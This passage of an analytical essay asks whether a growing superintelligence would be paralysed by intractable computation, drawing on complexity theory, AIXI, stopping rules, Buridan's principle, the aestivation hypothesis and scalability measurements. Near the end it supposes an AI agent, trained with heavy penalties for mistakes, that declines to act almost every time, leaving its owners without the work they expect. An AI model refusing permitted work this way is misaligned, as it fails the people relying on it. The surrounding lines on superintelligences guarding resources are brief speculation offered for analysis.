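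This result matters most for a system whose parts are far apart. David Pynadath and Milind Tambe showed in 2002 that if agents can communicate freely, their joint problem is no harder than planning for a single agent with a partial view. The keepers could pool their readings every hour and act as one person with two gates. In a planet-sized machine, however, pooling every reading before every action is full integration, and it brings back the delays that physics imposes. If the designers instead let the fast parts act alone, they face the harder planning problem, and nobody can compute in time how the parts should best work together.

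Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) that guaranteeing a joint plan within a small fixed margin of the best is just as hard as finding the best one. Goldman and Zilberstein showed in 2004 that dividing the labour makes the problem easier. It drops to NP-complete when each agent fully sees and affects only its own part of the world and the agents are linked only by a shared goal. A designer can try to build a large system this way.

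The keepers can still act. They can agree in spring that each will open her gate whenever her gauge reads high. This rule may be far from optimal on some nights, but following it takes only a second. The theorem is a good reason to expect imperfect coordination in a widely spread system, which is closer to loss of unity than to paralysis.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that would never move

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of an ideal agent for any computable environment. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rejects those that contradict what it has seen. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will go on choosing in the same way. Genewein and colleagues,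 including Hutter, treat this kind of Universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to sum over infinitely many programs. Some of these run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all of them. Hutter therefore also defined AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. AIXItl first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward. Before each action, it runs every program for which it has found such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. There are about 2ˡ programs, so each action takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps.

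If l is 100 bits, about 13 characters of text, and t is 1,000,000 steps, a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 billion years per action, roughly three times the age of the universe. If l is 1,000 bits, which still fits in a text message, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. Even if every program took a single step, one kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's physical limit would then need about 10²⁵⁰ seconds per action.

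A literal AIXItl would be paralysed because it would spend nearly all its time trying every program. Each program it chooses between needs only a million steps per action, which would take a trillionth of a second on the same machine. Someone who found a good program another way, such as by training, would therefore have a fast agent. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a rough approximation to AIXI that replaced the sum over all programs with a restricted class of models and the full search with random sampling. It learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man with a limited view.

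### From an intractable optimum to a paralysed agent

The best-known recent argument from intractability against human-level AI comes from Iris van Rooij and colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, with all the error-free data on human behaviour she wants and any learning method she can think of. She must produce, in feasible time, a program of limited size that matches human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They prove that a method that always succeeded would also solve NP-hard problems efficiently, and conclude that learning from data will not produce human-level AI in practice.

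Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof has to cover essentially arbitrary patterns of situations and behaviour, but human behaviour is one particular pattern and may be much easier to learn. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that a given learning system learns easily. I think this objection succeeds. In any case, the theorem is about whether engineers could build such a system through machine learning, not whether the system would act in time once it existed.

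An earlier letter by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij, *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), is more relevant to paralysis. The letter points out that many approximations of Bayesian calculations are intractable too. Psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner therefore can't solve the problem just by saying, as they often do, that the brain only approximates these calculations. The letter proposes identifying the features of real situations that make the calculations feasible, which implies that minds cope because the problems they face are not arbitrary.

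Toby Walsh makes a similar point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He grants that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI relies on heuristics, which are rules that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. But he adds that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence won't be able to solve some classes of problem even approximately. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) responds to the related argument about undecidable problems, which no algorithm can settle. He writes that a system doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Both seem right to me, and an agent that can't solve one problem can still work on others.

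The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the fullest reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The essay addresses people who think complexity will keep AI weak, but most of it also applies to those who expect paralysis. We can infer little about typical cases from a theorem about the worst case, and such a theorem doesn't account for how fast a particular machine runs. An agent can also use randomness, accept a slightly worse answer or change the problem. For example, a warehouse owner can make navigation easier for robots by painting lines on the floor, without any better algorithm.

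Gwern gives impressive examples of large problems that computers have solved or nearly solved. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. In a planning competition problem about satellites, with 989,250 possible actions, a program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time it took to translate the problem into logic. A reader who knew only that such problems are NP-hard or worse would not have predicted these results.

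These puzzles, though, come with all the facts given in advance, so they don't show how well an agent can plan with partial information or how well separated parts can coordinate. For most real decisions, no one can say whether a plan falls short of the best one by 0.05% or 50%. Some problems are also hard in nearly every case because someone designed them to be. A good cipher is meant to resist attack with almost any key, so a superintelligence might well fail to decode a message in time. Gwern answers that spies rarely break ciphers by mathematics when they can steal the key.

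Eurasia Review describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that illustrates the gap between finding a good plan and proving it the best. Keld Helsgaun found a route on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no other route could be shorter by even a hundredth of one per cent. The proof that his was the shortest came on 20 May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. A lorry driver who didn't require the proof could have driven the best route fourteen months earlier, without knowing it was the best.

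An agent is paralysed only if it refuses to act until it has found the optimum, like Dennett's robot, which kept checking every consequence while the bomb ticked. Complexity theory doesn't require an agent to behave that way, and theories of when to stop thinking offer other rules. As far as anyone knows, the theorems also apply to brains, yet people and animals act all the time.

A system with more data faces a larger problem only if it uses all of that data. A machine with a million gauges can still solve the two-gauge problem that a human keeper would solve.

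### The 2026 refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, but it would leave open how much longer these problems take. For a more exact answer, researchers have assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

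Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) by AI systems. OpenAI announced one on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026), OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review but said their involvement did not certify the proof.

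The hypothesis is very probably false. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but considered ETH "toast". He also reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. In November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treated the refutation as settled, although Eurasia Review still described the results as claims in December.

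The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, for some constant C. The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems take exponential time, and those arguments no longer work as written. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the conclusions survive in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. For a typical problem, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, while the older conjecture rules out exponents such as n^0.99. At n = 1,000, that is 933 in place of 1,000, if we take the formulas at face value. No agent would notice the difference.

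An agent couldn't use the new algorithms either. Majdoddin (*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, 2026, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models) estimates that even an improved version of the Anthropic method overtakes the best existing algorithms at around 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Writing that number in binary would take about a gigabyte, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 2²⁶⁶, fits in 34 bytes. He also argues that no algorithm of the same general type can overtake the existing ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better engineering of that approach won't be enough. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody would feel immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Williams was more hopeful that much more efficient ways of computing might follow.

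Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds a similar obstacle in problems that impose a condition on the solution as a whole, such as choosing sites for relay stations that must form one connected network. The natural way to express connectedness as a list of conditions uses so many variables that the gain disappears.

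The hardness results for inference and planning do not depend on ETH. Those of Cooper, and of Dagum and Luby, assume only that P ≠ NP, and the one for planning with partial observation needs only the weaker assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem rules out polynomial time without any unproven assumption. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogous conjecture about computing with polynomials, and that neither proves P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would only confirm what researchers already assume when they call these problems hard, and it would not make any agent slower.

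## Theories of when to stop thinking and act

An agent that cannot compute the best action in time has to settle for another, so it needs a rule for when to stop thinking and act. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed such rules since the 1950s as part of the theory of bounded rationality.

### Rules for stopping

The economist Herbert Simon suggested in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people rarely compare all their options. They set an aspiration level, a quality they will be content with, then look at options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. Simon later called this satisficing. Suppose a traveller is looking for a hotel, the quality of each hotel is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each visit takes effort worth 0.02 on the same scale. If she can already have a room of quality a, one more visit improves on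 it by (1 − a)²/2 on average. Her best aspiration level is 0.8, where this gain equals the effort of a visit, and she will need about five visits. If each visit took effort worth 0.5, she should take the first room she sees.

A satisficer can be paralysed by an aspiration level that is too high. A traveller who insists on a quality of 1.1, which no option reaches, will search all night. Simon's remedy was to lower the level when the search finds nothing acceptable.

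In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort spent thinking, from "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his definition of type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II agent stops thinking when no other course of thought and action would have had a higher expected utility, after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. A type II chess player with a minute per move would examine only the positions that lead to the best move anyone could find in a minute. But working out which positions those are could take far longer than a minute, so Good's definition is more useful as a standard for judging agents than as a procedure for them to follow.

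Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Do the Right Thing* (1991) treats each computation as an action with its own value. That value is how much the computation is expected to improve the agent's choice of action, minus what is lost by the delay. The agent stops when no available computation has a positive value, so it never does a computation that it knows cannot change its decision. Under this rule, Dennett's robot R1D1 would not have started its proof about the wagon's wheels, because no answer would have changed what it did with the wagon.

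Russell and Wefald made the calculation practical by considering one computation at a time, but this can make an agent stop thinking too early. For example, a driver might know a short cut over two bridges, both of which are probably closed. Learning that one bridge is open would not change her route, so neither check seems worthwhile on its own, but learning that both are open would save her an hour.

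Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, applies the same theory to people. In his version, the agent picks the computation that gives the highest expected utility for the resulting action, minus a penalty for the computation. He uses the Rubik's cube to show how much this trade-off can save. Every position can be solved in at most 20 moves, but storing the shortest solutions takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, with methods that fit in a short booklet.

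Other researchers made the computations themselves easier to interrupt. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the anytime algorithm in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). It has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer improves the longer the algorithm runs. A graph of answer quality against running time is called the algorithm's performance profile. Shlomo Zilberstein later described agents that consult this profile as they run and stop when they are interrupted or when the next expected improvement is worth less than the delay.

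Some methods must know in advance how long they have. Russell and Zilberstein showed in *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991) how to make these interruptible too. The agent runs the method with a budget of one second, then two, then four, then eight, and so on, and keeps the latest finished answer. Whenever the agent is interrupted, the last finished run used more than a quarter of the total time. This makes it much harder to defend the premise that an agent can't stop early with a useful answer, though the premise would still hold for a method that produces nothing useful on less than its full budget.

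### Choosing the program instead of the thought

Metareasoning also takes time, and an agent that carefully estimated the value of every possible computation might never perform any of them. Russell and Subramanian therefore move the optimisation from the agent to its designer. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program its machine could run would get better results, on average, in its environment. Such an agent stops thinking when its program stops, and it need not work out whether that is the right time.

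They again use chess as an example. A program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and will keep searching after it has lost on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of these must play best under tournament rules, though nobody knows which. A bounded-optimal player is therefore always possible on a given machine, even though a perfect player usually isn't.

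Russell and Subramanian identify the best program for some simple cases. Their agent has a library of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. It could be a machine that sorts letters by postcode and jams if it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives. If the deadline is known, the agent should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, it should run the procedure that maximises quality minus c times the running time.

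An uncertain deadline favours starting with a quick procedure. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, and the agent has three procedures that take two, five and seven seconds and produce results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Running only the seven-second procedure gives an average quality of 0.21, because the deadline usually comes before it finishes. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one gives 0.25.

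The letter sorter also shows that an agent is always doing something, even while it thinks. In the model, an undecided agent outputs a "null action", which leaves the letter in place, blocking the next one. Whether it is safe to keep thinking depends on the effects of the null action.

### A worked example

Suppose a computer plans routes for an ambulance. Sending the ambulance by the obvious road scores 0 and the best possible route scores 1. After t seconds of thought, the plan's quality is

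1 − e^(−t/s)

where s measures the planner's slowness. After s seconds the planner has made 63% of the possible improvement. Each second of delay costs c, so the net result is 1 − e^(−t/s) − ct. Another second of thought adds about e^(−t/s)/s, which shrinks as time passes, and the planner should stop when this has fallen to c. Solving for t gives the best stopping time:

t = s × ln(1/(cs))

If cs is 1 or more, even the first moment of thought takes away at least as much as it adds, so the best stopping time is zero. The results for c = 0.01 are as follows.

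| Slowness s | Best stopping time | Plan quality | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.6 seconds | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 10 seconds | 23 seconds | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 37 seconds | 37 seconds | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 90 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100 seconds or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a planner's slowness increases to about 37 seconds, it should think for longer. Beyond that, it should think for less time, and at a slowness of 100 seconds it should send the ambulance by the obvious road at once. The best stopping time never exceeds 1/(ec), about 37 seconds here, however slow the planner is. So if a system becomes slower and slower as it grows, but has a sensible stopping rule, it ends up acting promptly on poor plans. It loses the benefit of its intelligence for that task, but it is neither late nor paralysed.

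This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that a usable default exists. Dennett's first robot, R1, acted on its default and brought the bomb out with the battery. If acting at once scored −10 instead of 0, and thought improved the plan along the same curve, the best stopping time for a planner with a slowness of 100 seconds would rise from zero to 240 seconds. A good default reduces the need for thought. If the obvious road already scored 0.5, any planner with a slowness of 50 seconds or more should act at once.

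The formula also assumes that the first seconds of thought help the most. If a system must integrate all its data before it knows anything, the whole improvement comes when it finishes, after T seconds. It should wait that long if the improvement is worth more than cT, which here means if T is under 100 seconds. Otherwise it should not start. So even a system that cannot interrupt its main computation can avoid a long delay by skipping it, provided the system has a default action and knows roughly how long the computation will take.

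Russell and Subramanian point out that, strictly speaking, delay never causes losses at a constant rate, because losses cannot grow for ever. If delay does no harm until a hard deadline at 60 seconds, the planner should think for the full 60 seconds. The formula also treats thinking and acting as alternatives, although they can happen together. An ambulance can set off along the obvious road while the computer keeps planning, and the driver can turn when a better route arrives, so the extra planning time does much less harm.

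A large system won't necessarily find good plans quickly. Griffiths argues that people rely on subgoals and other shortcuts because their time, computation and communication are limited, and that machines can often escape these limits by adding processors and copying data. He expects a space probe with little power and slow communication links to think more like people. A planet-sized computer would have plenty of power, but the links between its distant parts would also be slow.

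### Deciding how long to decide

Evaluating the ambulance planner's formula takes time, so perhaps the planner should first consider whether the formula is worth using, and before that, whether that question is worth considering. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967, using the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires the gambler to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

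*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) describes how deciding how to make a choice can lead to further choices. Suppose you can take either $100 or an unknown sum, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. You could guess, or you could test the number. If you don't know how long the test will take, you could also look for a better method or buy a book that lists methods. Each new option brings uncertainties, which add more options.

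Lipman proves that this expansion ends in a set of options that already includes every way of learning more about the options in it, although reaching that set may take more steps than an ordinary infinite sequence contains. He emphasises that the theorist, not the person choosing, goes through these steps to describe the choice completely. The person then picks whatever looks best.

This removes the paradox but doesn't determine how long to test the number. The person's view of the options may be badly wrong, and Lipman's set includes procedures that never stop computing. His theorem shows that "choose the best way of choosing" is a consistent idea, but not that every agent who tries to follow it will act.

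An agent can end the regress of thinking about how long to think with a simple timer, because the exact stopping time matters little. The ambulance planner with a slowness of ten seconds does best if it stops after 23 seconds, with a net result of 0.67, compared with 0.63 after 15 seconds and 0.62 after 35. An agent whose rule of thumb stops it anywhere in that range can gain at most 0.05 by working out the best moment, and five more seconds of thought would cancel that gain. Thinking about how to spend those five seconds could gain even less, so no level of the regress matters much. Developers can also train an agent to choose how long to think without a separate calculation.

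### What to leave out

A timer makes an agent stop, but the agent still has to spend the time on the right questions. Dennett's robots illustrate this difficulty, known as the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the name first referred to a narrow problem in logic. Suppose a program has two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a box blue and then moves it into the garden, the program cannot deduce that the box is still blue, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a box also changes its colour. Adding a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged would take nearly as many rules as there are pairs of actions and properties, which is close to 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Researchers eventually found ways to write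 a general default that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change, and the narrow problem is now more or less solved, according to the encyclopedia.

Philosophers ask the broader question of how a robot can tell which of its beliefs an action affects, a problem that seems to get worse with more data. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update its beliefs about the cup, and perhaps about a spoon in the cup, but not about the temperature or the date. A robot with near-human knowledge would have an enormous number of beliefs to check every time it moved its arm. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

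Most programs of the kind Fodor had in mind use the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the facts that an action is known to change. A robot that works this way may forget the spoon and drop it on the floor, but it won't stand in front of the cupboard for ever. The strategy avoids R2D1's mistake of examining every irrelevant fact in order to ignore it, because it never looks those facts up.

Fodor was not satisfied with this kind of answer, because which facts are relevant depends on the task, and almost any fact could be relevant to some task. A robot need not be perfect, since people make mistakes too, but its designer still needs a way to decide which facts it can ignore. Fodor is right, because an agent told to do only valuable computations must be able to estimate which ones are valuable, and the theory of bounded rationality does not provide those estimates.

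The main obstacle, however, is knowing what to look for, not the quantity of data. In the encyclopedia's example, a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion pages in a fraction of a second, but the hard part is knowing to search for those words. Dennett observes that he can make himself a midnight snack without considering whether mayonnaise dissolves knives, though he could not say how his brain manages this. A system that could not do the same would not be a superintelligence, since it would fail at a task that people find easy. The frame problem is therefore a reason to doubt that designers can build a superintelligence out of explicit lists of facts, but a much weaker reason to expect an existing superintelligence to be paralysed.

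### Buridan's ass

In an old philosophical story, a donkey exactly halfway between two bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport turned the story into a claim about physics in *Buridan's Principle* (1984), which argues that no device can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity.

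His argument assumes only that the donkey's position after t seconds varies continuously with its starting position, so that a tiny change in the start makes only a tiny change in the outcome. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. Somewhere between the bales, there must then be starting points from which the donkey has reached neither bale after t seconds. This is true for every t, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

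The usual suggestion is a default, such as "go left if you can't decide". Lamport replies that the donkey then has to decide whether it can't decide, and the same argument applies to that decision. The ambulance planner's timer has the same weakness, because if a better plan arrives at almost exactly the moment the timer runs out, the computer must determine which came first. Random noise doesn't help either, because it is as likely to push the donkey towards the point of indecision as away from it.

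Engineers call this the arbiter problem. A computer must determine whether a signal from a keyboard or a network arrived before or after a certain instant, and the circuit that does this occasionally hovers between 0 and 1. Lamport writes that some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. With a good design, though, the chance that the circuit is still between 0 and 1 falls exponentially with time.

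The chance that a circuit is still undecided shrinks very quickly with time. If, for illustration, it halves every tenth of a nanosecond, then after ten nanoseconds it is less than one in 10³⁰, and a circuit making a billion decisions a second would be late about once in 40 trillion years. A machine with a million times as many circuits would be equally safe if each had two more nanoseconds to decide. The principle is real, but a bigger system can deal with it with very little extra delay.

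The result also depends on the assumption of continuity. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* mentions reasonable mathematical models, combining discrete and continuous quantities, in which reliable arbiters are possible. Lamport accepts that no experiment could prove that a decision needs unlimited time. Engineers can, however, demonstrate long delays in rare cases. A test circuit that searches for the point of indecision can make an arbiter that normally decides in a microsecond take milliseconds.

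People may hesitate for the same reason, for example when a traffic light has just started to change. In a note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport describes a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two alternatives. The paper's formula predicted that the time would grow without limit as the alternatives became equal. The formula fitted the data perfectly, but the paper showed a curve with a maximum instead and never mentioned the difference.

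When indecision would have serious consequences, an agent can often make it harmless before starting to decide. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road may be unable to choose left or right in time. If she can brake before choosing, she will not hit the tree, and she is very unlikely to sit there undecided for long.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Failing to act is paralysis only if acting would serve the agent's goals better. Suppose a calculation would take eight years on today's computers, and computers double in speed every two years. A researcher who starts now finishes in eight years, but one who does nothing for three years and then buys a new computer finishes in less than six years in total, so she is right to wait.

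The aestivation hypothesis, named after the practice of sleeping through a hot season, extends this reasoning to whole civilisations. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) offer it in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* as an explanation of why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Under Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the radiation that fills space gets colder as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled from roughly 3 degrees above absolute zero to less than 10⁻²⁹ of a degree. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is now. By this reckoning, the mass-energy of the Earth alone could eventually power more computation than that of the whole observable universe could today. On this view, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should secure its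 resources and stay dormant until the universe is colder.

Waiting works only if the civilisation values the distant future nearly as much as the present, keeps control of its territory and stops its own members from using the saved resources early. Sandberg and colleagues think that advanced minds might find the wait easy because they could pause themselves and experience it as an instant.

The civilisation must also have a time to wake up. If space went on cooling for ever, the civilisation would always gain by waiting a little longer, and would never use its resources. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Each postponement would be sensible, yet the civilisation would be paralysed and achieve nothing. The paradox does not arise in current cosmology, because the temperature eventually stops falling. A civilisation might reasonably wake earlier,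 after some 270 billion years, when further cooling would no longer make errors in its memory easier to prevent.

A message crossing such a civilisation would take 326 million years if it were the size of a supercluster of galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues consider this delay tolerable because little would happen outside the civilisation that required a quick response. The delay would least affect goals that each region could pursue by itself, but a computation that had to update the whole civilisation at every step would run very slowly.

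The physics behind the hypothesis is doubtful. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilisation doesn't have to dump its waste heat into the radiation of empty space. The universe is full of things not yet in equilibrium, such as hot bodies near cold ones. An engine running between two such bodies can power the erasure of bits and deposit the resulting disorder in the colder one, until both reach the same temperature. Erasing one bit of error uses up one bit of order, whatever the temperature of space.

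A civilisation that works in this way loses nothing by starting now. Bennett and colleagues conclude that it would have reason to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. A colder background would then be an advantage, though they are unsure whether this would hold in a more realistic model of the expanding universe. Until then, the falling temperature is an extra reason to expand, because even inert matter can be used to build containers that trap radiation for later use.

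This objection seems to refute the claim that aliens should be asleep today. It also reveals a weakness in any argument that a very intelligent agent will wait. Such an argument depends on the agent being unable to act now and still get the benefit of waiting, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to find a way to do both.

### Passive by choice

Patience alone would not keep a superintelligence inactive for long. If the loss from delay were a millionth per second instead of a hundredth, the best stopping time for the earlier ambulance planner, with its slowness of ten seconds, would rise from 23 seconds to only 115. An agent ten thousand times more patient thinks just five times as long because each further second of thought adds less than the one before. To stay passive for years, it would need a reason other than the benefit of more thinking.

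A superintelligence could have a reason to wait if the reward for acting grew in the meantime. As a rough rule, an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the combined rate at which the agent discounts the future and risks losing its chance. Suppose the reward grows by 5% a year and the only reason to hurry is that a rival might take it. The agent should wait if the yearly risk of that is 3%, but act if it is 7%. A superintelligence without serious competitors would therefore be freer to wait than one in a race.

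An agent can also have good reason to wait when an action is irreversible and useful information is on its way. Suppose it is deciding whether to demolish an old dam, and a survey is due next month. Waiting would lose a month, but a wrong decision could lose far more. Once the survey arrives, the agent no longer has this reason to wait.

A superintelligence might also have goals that are easy to satisfy. Sandberg and colleagues mention "stay at home" civilisations, which want only a limited amount and can wait for it in their own neighbourhood. They add that this would be risky if more expansive civilisations existed, so even an agent with modest goals has some reason to keep watch and defend itself.

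Designers could make an agent passive without intending to. If they penalise it heavily for mistakes and give it little credit for results, doing nothing becomes an excellent default that further thought can hardly improve on. The agent would decline to act almost every time, quickly and correctly by its own standards. This would look like paralysis to its owners, but they would have to change its goals to fix it, because more processors or faster links would not help.

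An agent that has a reason to wait can stop waiting when that reason changes. The sleeping civilisations in the aestivation hypothesis would still guard their territory, and Sandberg and colleagues predict that they would suppress natural processes that waste the resources they are saving. Anyone who mistook their inactivity for weakness and began to use up those resources would give them a reason to act.

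## Measurements of large computer networks: delay, load and consistency

A good stopping rule limits the harm that slow thinking does, but we also need to know how slow a large system becomes. Engineers have measured this in services that run on thousands of machines. Light delay inside a data hall is only a few microseconds, so other causes of delay usually matter more.

### Volume and load

Bandwidth limits how quickly a system can bring its data together in one place. One exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, so a link that carries one terabit (10¹² bits) per second needs 8 million seconds to move it, which is about 93 days. A thousand such links would need a little over two hours. A system that collected a new exabyte every day and sent all of it to one place would need at least 93 of these links. With fewer, the backlog would keep growing and the system would never finish integrating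 its data.

Sending the question to the data is usually much quicker than moving the data to the question. By 2013, Google's search service could update its results while a user was still typing. It searched many terabytes spread over thousands of servers and answered within a few tens of milliseconds. Each server searched its own share and sent only a short answer back across the network.

Requests also have to queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random moments at a single server and take varying amounts of time to serve. The mean time a request spends there, including its own service, is

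service time / (1 − load)

At 50% load, the average response time is twice the service time. At 90% it is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred times. A server that is busy 99% of the time has almost no spare capacity, so it takes a very long time to clear a random burst of requests. At 100% load, the queue grows without limit.

The formula contains the load but not the size of the system. A request spends an average of 100 milliseconds at a server with 99% load and a service time of 1 millisecond, and making the server 10% faster cuts this to about 9 milliseconds. If a server becomes ten times faster and receives ten times as many requests, its load stays the same and each request spends a tenth as long there. Queueing is therefore a good reason to keep spare capacity, but it doesn't make large systems slower than small ones with the same load.

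### When extra machines reduce the work done

Some work can't be divided. If a fraction α of a job must run on one machine at a time, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up from N machines:

speed-up = N / (1 + α(N − 1))

With α at 1%, 100 machines do the job about 50 times faster than one, and 10,000 machines do it 99 times faster. No number of machines can make it more than 100 times faster.

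Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job size. John Gustafson's modification lets the job grow with the number of machines, which gives a speed-up of α + (1 − α)N, or about 9,900 for the 10,000 machines. So a superintelligence that doubled its hardware might not decide any sooner, but it could consider nearly twice as much in the same time. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, cautions that speed-ups proportional to the number of machines have been hard to achieve in practice. He also shows that Amdahl's law describes the worst case of a queue, where all the processors send their requests at once.

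Under both laws an extra machine may be useless, but it never does harm. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added a term that lets it do harm. His universal scalability law gives the throughput of N machines, meaning the work they complete per second, relative to that of one machine:

N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α measures the time lost waiting for shared resources, as in Amdahl's law, and β measures the time spent keeping the machines' data consistent. The β term grows with the number of pairs of machines, because each machine may have to exchange data with every other. Ten machines form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Throughput peaks at about √((1 − α)/β) machines and falls as more are added.

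Gunther, Subramanyam and Parvu (2011), in *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores*, fitted the formula to measurements of real programs, including memcached, which holds frequently used web data in memory. They varied the number of threads (streams of instructions that run side by side) that memcached used.

| Program | α | β | Estimated peak |
|---|---|---|---|
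| memcached, version 1.2.8 | 0.0255 | 0.0210 | 7 threads |
| Graph algorithms on a graphics processor | 0.1008 | 0.00405 | 15 threads |
| Java business application, tested at low load | 0.0000149 | 0.0000000067 | 12,000 users |
| The same application, tested at higher load | 0 | 0.00000024 | 2,000 users |

According to the fitted formula, seven memcached threads do about 3.4 times as much work as one, but twelve do only 3.0 times as much. The measurements stopped at twelve threads. If the formula held up to a hundred threads, together they would do less than half the work of a single thread.

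The main cause was a lock that let only one thread use the stored data at a time. Engineers divided the data into sections, each with its own lock, and let every thread keep its own statistics. In a separate comparison, the original program peaked at about 22 threads, and these changes raised the estimated peak to 48.

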